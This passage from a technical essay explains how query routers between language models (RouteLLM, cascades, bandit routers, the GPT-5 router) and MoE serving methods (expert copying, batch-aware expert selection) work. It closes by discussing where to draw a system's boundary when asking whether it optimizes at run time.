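With GPT-4 as the strong model and Mixtral as the weak one, the best router closed half the quality gap on a set of open-ended questions by sending 13% of them to GPT-4, compared with 49% for random selection. Its training data included comparisons judged by GPT-4. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, routers trained only on Chatbot Arena did about as well as random selection. Adding roughly 1,500 MMLU questions with known answers to the training data reduced the share of GPT-4 calls needed to close half the gap from about 50% to 35%. One would expect an amortized map to depend on similar training data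 in this way.

Ong and colleagues then replaced both models with Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, without retraining the routers. The same router had to send 32% of the open-ended questions to the strong model, compared with 50% for random selection. The router receives only the query, so changing the models could not change its estimates. It had apparently learned which questions are hard, rather than how a particular model would answer them.

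One of the four routers in *RouteLLM* runs an optimization for each query. It weights past votes by how similar their prompts are to the new one, then finds which strengths for the two models best fit the weighted votes. The closest past prompt counts ten times as much as an unrelated one. If the strong model won on the closest prompt and lost on two unrelated ones, P(q) is 10/12, or 0.83. This router handled 2.9 queries per second, while the fastest trained router handled 155, though on different hardware. On the open-ended questions, it was slightly better than the fastest trained router when both used only Chatbot Arena data, and slightly worse when both also used GPT-4's judgments.

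### Adding a price

A more general design predicts the quality Q of each model's answer and picks the model with the highest value of

Q − λc

where c is the price of an answer and λ is the price weight, the amount of quality the operator would give up to save one cent. In this example, the qualities and prices are invented.

| Model | Predicted quality | Price in cents | Value at λ = 0.05 | Value at λ = 0.1 | Value at λ = 0.5 |
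|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.695 | 0.69 | **0.65** |
| Medium | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.775 | **0.75** | 0.55 |
| Large | 0.90 | 2.0 | **0.80** | 0.70 | −0.10 |

As λ rises, the choice moves from the large model to the medium one and then to the small one. The predictions stay the same, so the operator can change λ at any time without retraining.

The best router in *RouteLLM* on the open-ended questions is close to this design. It learns a quality score δ for each pair of model and query, and computes P(q) as σ(δ_strong − δ_weak). Picking the model with the higher δ − λc gives the same choice as setting the threshold to

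α = σ(λ(c_strong − c_weak))

so raising α amounts to raising the price weight.

A standard MoE router has no such setting. Someone could subtract a penalty from each expert's score, much as the serving system RankCast penalizes overloaded processors. But training does not fit the scores to any measure of quality, so we can't tell how much quality a score difference of 0.5 represents.

A router between models can also lack the setting. Ashley, Parikh and colleagues (2025) built one on the MoE pattern in *Mixture of Thoughts*, with seven frozen language models as the experts. The router scores all seven from the prompt and activates the few that score highest. The top-scoring model writes the answer, drawing on the internal vectors of the other active models. They trained the router on the next-token loss and a load-balancing term, neither of which includes a price.

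### Checking an answer before escalating

A cascade runs a cheap model first and calls a more expensive one only if the first model's answer fails a check. Ong and colleagues cite FrugalGPT, which queries models one after another until it gets a reliable response, and AutoMix, in which a small model verifies its own answer before the query may go to a larger one.

Suppose a cascade uses the small and large models from the table, and 70% of the small model's answers pass the check. Ignoring the cost of checking, the average price is 0.1 + 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.7 cents, compared with 2.0 cents for always using the large model. But the hard questions take longer because both models answer them, and any wrong answer that passes the check goes to the user.

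A cascade checks the answer the cheap model wrote, so it evaluates an option on the current input, which the routers in *RouteLLM* do not. But it stops at the first acceptable answer, without testing whether the large model would have done better. LLM-Blender, another system that Ong and colleagues mention, makes this comparison by having several models answer and selecting the best response.

Comparing finished answers takes a lot of computation, and it helps only if the system can tell which answer is better. Ashley and colleagues tested a voting method on their pool of seven models. It took 344 minutes to complete five benchmarks, against about 40 for a single model, and averaged 54.4% accuracy, slightly below the best single model's 54.6%. RouterDC, a trained router that selects one model per query before any answer is generated, reached 58.5% in 47 minutes. Voting probably did worse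 than routing because agreement among models is a poor measure of correctness.

### Routers that learn from use

The routers described so far keep the same weights after training. An operator can instead retrain the router on users' reactions at intervals, or update it after every answer with a bandit algorithm. Bandit algorithms are named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because they learn how well an option works only by trying it, just as a gambler learns what a machine pays only by playing it.

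A simple bandit algorithm keeps an average rating for each model. It sends, say, 95% of queries to the model with the highest average and the rest to a model picked at random. Suppose model A averages 0.70 over many answers and model B averages 0.60 over five. If B's next two answers each earn a rating of 1, its average rises to 0.67 and then to 0.71, and B becomes the default. Without the random picks, B would get no more queries and its average would stay at 0.60. Idle experts in an MoE layer have the same problem during training.

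The best-known router that learns from use is the one OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. The GPT-5 system card describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that picks between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals that include users switching models, how often users prefer a response, and measured correctness. The card doesn't specify the algorithm or how often the router's weights change, so OpenAI could be using a bandit method, periodic retraining or something else.

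GPT-5's router was unpopular at first. Fortune (2025) reported that many people blamed it for the disappointing launch, and that many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model. Within days, OpenAI added manual modes called Auto, Fast and Thinking, and brought the older GPT-4o back for paying users. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*, some users suspected that the router steered expensive requests to cheaper models. OpenAI does not name price among the router's training signals, but it introduces the list with "including", so the list may be incomplete.

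OpenAI later removed the router for users on the free and $5 plans and made the fast GPT-5.2 Instant their default, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which cites WIRED. When GPT-6 came to ChatGPT in October 2026, Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users got GPT-6 Sol, while Free and Go users got the less capable GPT-6 Luna, as Engadget's *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* reports. Users can also select a thinking level, from Instant to Pro, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Gets GPT-6 And Intelligent UI For Interactive Answers*. Neither GPT-6 article mentions a router. Assigning a model by subscription plan is a fixed rule that does not depend on the user's question.

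### Copying busy experts

Serving software also decides how to divide a single MoE model's work among processors. A large model's experts are spread over many processors, and at each layer all the processors have to wait for the slowest. Suppose four processors hold one expert each, and the experts receive 50, 20, 20 and 10 tokens. The layer takes as long as the first processor needs for its 50 tokens. If the software puts a copy of the first expert on the fourth processor and splits that expert's tokens evenly between the two, the processors handle 25, 20, 20 and 35 tokens, so the largest load falls from 50 to 35. Keeping 30 of the tokens on the first processor and sending 20 to the fourth would reduce it to 30.

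Copies of an expert have the same weights as the original, so the model's output stays the same apart from rounding. This is the main difference from the balancing biases used in training, which change which experts process a token.

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek's software uses load statistics collected during use to choose which experts to copy, and updates the choice periodically, for example every ten minutes. DeepSeek was also exploring a way to compute a "globally optimal routing scheme" on the fly. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes a similar system for DeepSeek models on 288 processors. Each processor counts the tokens its experts receive, and the system gathers the counts about once a minute. An algorithm then picks experts to copy, up to a fixed limit, and assigns them to processors, starting with the busiest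 experts. The software loads the copies in the background.

*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* describes this as a division of labour. The router can keep sending more tokens to some experts than to others, and the serving software prevents this from slowing down the hardware. The software's objective is an even load, and it has no information about whether the experts suit the tokens they receive.

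### Routes that depend on other users

A service usually generates text for several users at once, advancing each answer by one token per step. For moderate numbers of users, most of the time in an MoE layer goes into fetching the experts' weights from memory. Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, model the time as

time = b × T + a × B × k

where T is the number of different experts fetched, B the number of tokens in the batch, k the number of experts per token, b the time to fetch an expert and a the time it needs to process a token. One token in Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128 experts per layer, but 16 tokens routed evenly and independently would use about 82 different ones. In practice the average was about 49, because the tokens came from similar texts.

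One method assigns each token its top few experts and fetches only those. It then fills the token's remaining places with the experts the router scores highest for that token among those already fetched for the batch.

In the toy MoE layer, "bank" in the river sentence normally goes to experts 1 and 3, and "bank" in the savings sentence goes to experts 2 and 3. Suppose two users send these sentences at the same time and the software guarantees each token only its top expert. It fetches experts 1 and 2, and both tokens use this pair. The river token runs expert 2, with a gate weight of 0.18, instead of expert 3 because of the other user's sentence. If the other user's token had expert 3 as its top expert, the river token would have kept its normal route.

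With three guaranteed experts per token and at most 16 users at a time, Qwen3-30B-A3B fetched about 25 experts per layer and its MoE layers ran 39% faster. Accuracy on graduate-level science questions was 58.6%, compared with 60.2% for the unchanged model and 45.7% without the extra experts from other tokens. Oncescu and colleagues report no statistically significant loss of accuracy across their tests. They also noticed that batches of seven tokens took longer than batches of eight, because the software padded the batches of seven with a filler token, which activated experts that no real token needed.

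Their method follows a fixed procedure and doesn't estimate what a missing expert would have contributed. Abbasi, Shi and Kolouri (2026), in *BASE*, make this estimate explicitly. (Their method is unrelated to the BASE layers that balance experts by auction.) They fix the number M of experts to fetch per layer and try to keep the layer's output as close as possible to what it would have been with all the selected experts. The cost of leaving out expert u is

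D_u = Σ wₜᵤ² |E_u(xₜ)|²

summed over the tokens t that selected it, where wₜᵤ is the gate weight and E_u(xₜ) the expert's output. If the costs simply add up, the best solution is to keep the M experts with the highest D_u. Outputs of different experts for the same token turned out to be almost at right angles, so the costs do nearly add up. In 95% of cases, assuming this made the error at most 3.2% larger than a selection that took the interactions into account.

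In the toy batch, expert 1 returns (4, 0) for the river token with a gate weight of 0.73, so the squared length of its weighted output is 0.73² × 16, or about 8.5. Suppose that for the savings token, expert 2 returns a vector of length 1 and expert 3 one of length 5. Expert 2's total is then about 0.7, and expert 3's is about 1.1, with 0.8 from the savings token and 0.3 from the river token. With M = 2, the software should fetch experts 1 and 3, which have the largest totals, although expert 2 was the savings token's first choice.

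Running the experts to measure their outputs would defeat the purpose, so Abbasi and colleagues trained a small linear predictor for each expert to estimate the size of the expert's output from the token's vector. At run time, the software uses these estimates to make a new selection at every layer and step.

In a comparison on Qwen3-30B-A3B, all methods fetched the same number of experts. Average accuracy was 55.5% when the software ranked experts by squared gate weights alone, 64.5% when it also used each expert's average output size, 73.5% with the predictors, and 73.6% with the true output sizes. The router's scores are evidently a poor guide to which experts contribute most to the output.

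With M = 16, the model generated text 60% faster than the unchanged model and averaged 82.47% accuracy on eight tests, compared with the unchanged model's 82.50%. With M = 10, accuracy was 76.4%, while the best competing method at a similar speed scored 46.9%. This gap is weak evidence of how Oncescu's method performs as its developers used it, because Abbasi and colleagues ran it with one or two guaranteed experts per token and Oncescu's team tested it with at least three.

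This method is designed to reproduce the original layer's output, so a perfect solution would only recover the unchanged model's answers, including its mistakes. Trained predictors estimate the costs. If someone replaced an expert's weights after the predictors were fitted, the expert's predicted cost for a token would stay the same.

### Where the boundary lies

A service could combine several of these components around the same frozen model.

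| Component | What it optimizes during use | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Standard router in an MoE layer | No objective that evaluates the experts' outputs | It applies its rule to every token at every MoE layer |
| Expert selection by Abbasi and colleagues | Predicted closeness to the original output, within a limit on experts | Every MoE layer and generation step |
| Expert copying | Load on the busiest processors | Every minute to every ten minutes |
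| Router with a price weight | Predicted quality minus weighted price | Once per query |
| GPT-5 router | Signals from users and measured correctness | Continuously, according to OpenAI |

Whether the system optimizes at run time therefore depends on where one draws its boundary. If the operator raises the price weight, the service starts sending some queries to a cheaper model, although nothing inside either model has changed. An experimenter who treated the whole service as one system would correctly conclude that its choices change with its objective, but would be wrong to attribute this to the attention layers or MoE routers inside the models. Conversely, finding no search inside a frozen network would not rule out search in the service built around it.

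The boundary also has to specify a time period. A router that learns from use may apply fixed weights to each query, as any amortized system does, while over a month its developers change those weights to improve users' reactions. Training and use then overlap, and the same router can be a fixed rule within one query and part of an optimization process across millions of queries.

Whether a system optimizes at run time is a trivial question if the system is defined broadly enough to include users who are optimizing. For example, a ChatGPT user who reads a poor answer from the fast model and switches to Thinking is running a cascade by hand. A claim about run-time optimization is therefore informative only if it specifies which component optimizes and what objective it uses.

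Boundaries can also move when engineers redesign a system. The GPT-5 system card announced a plan to merge the router and its models into a single model. That model would still have to determine how long to think about each question, but engineers would no longer have a separate router whose objective they could inspect or change.
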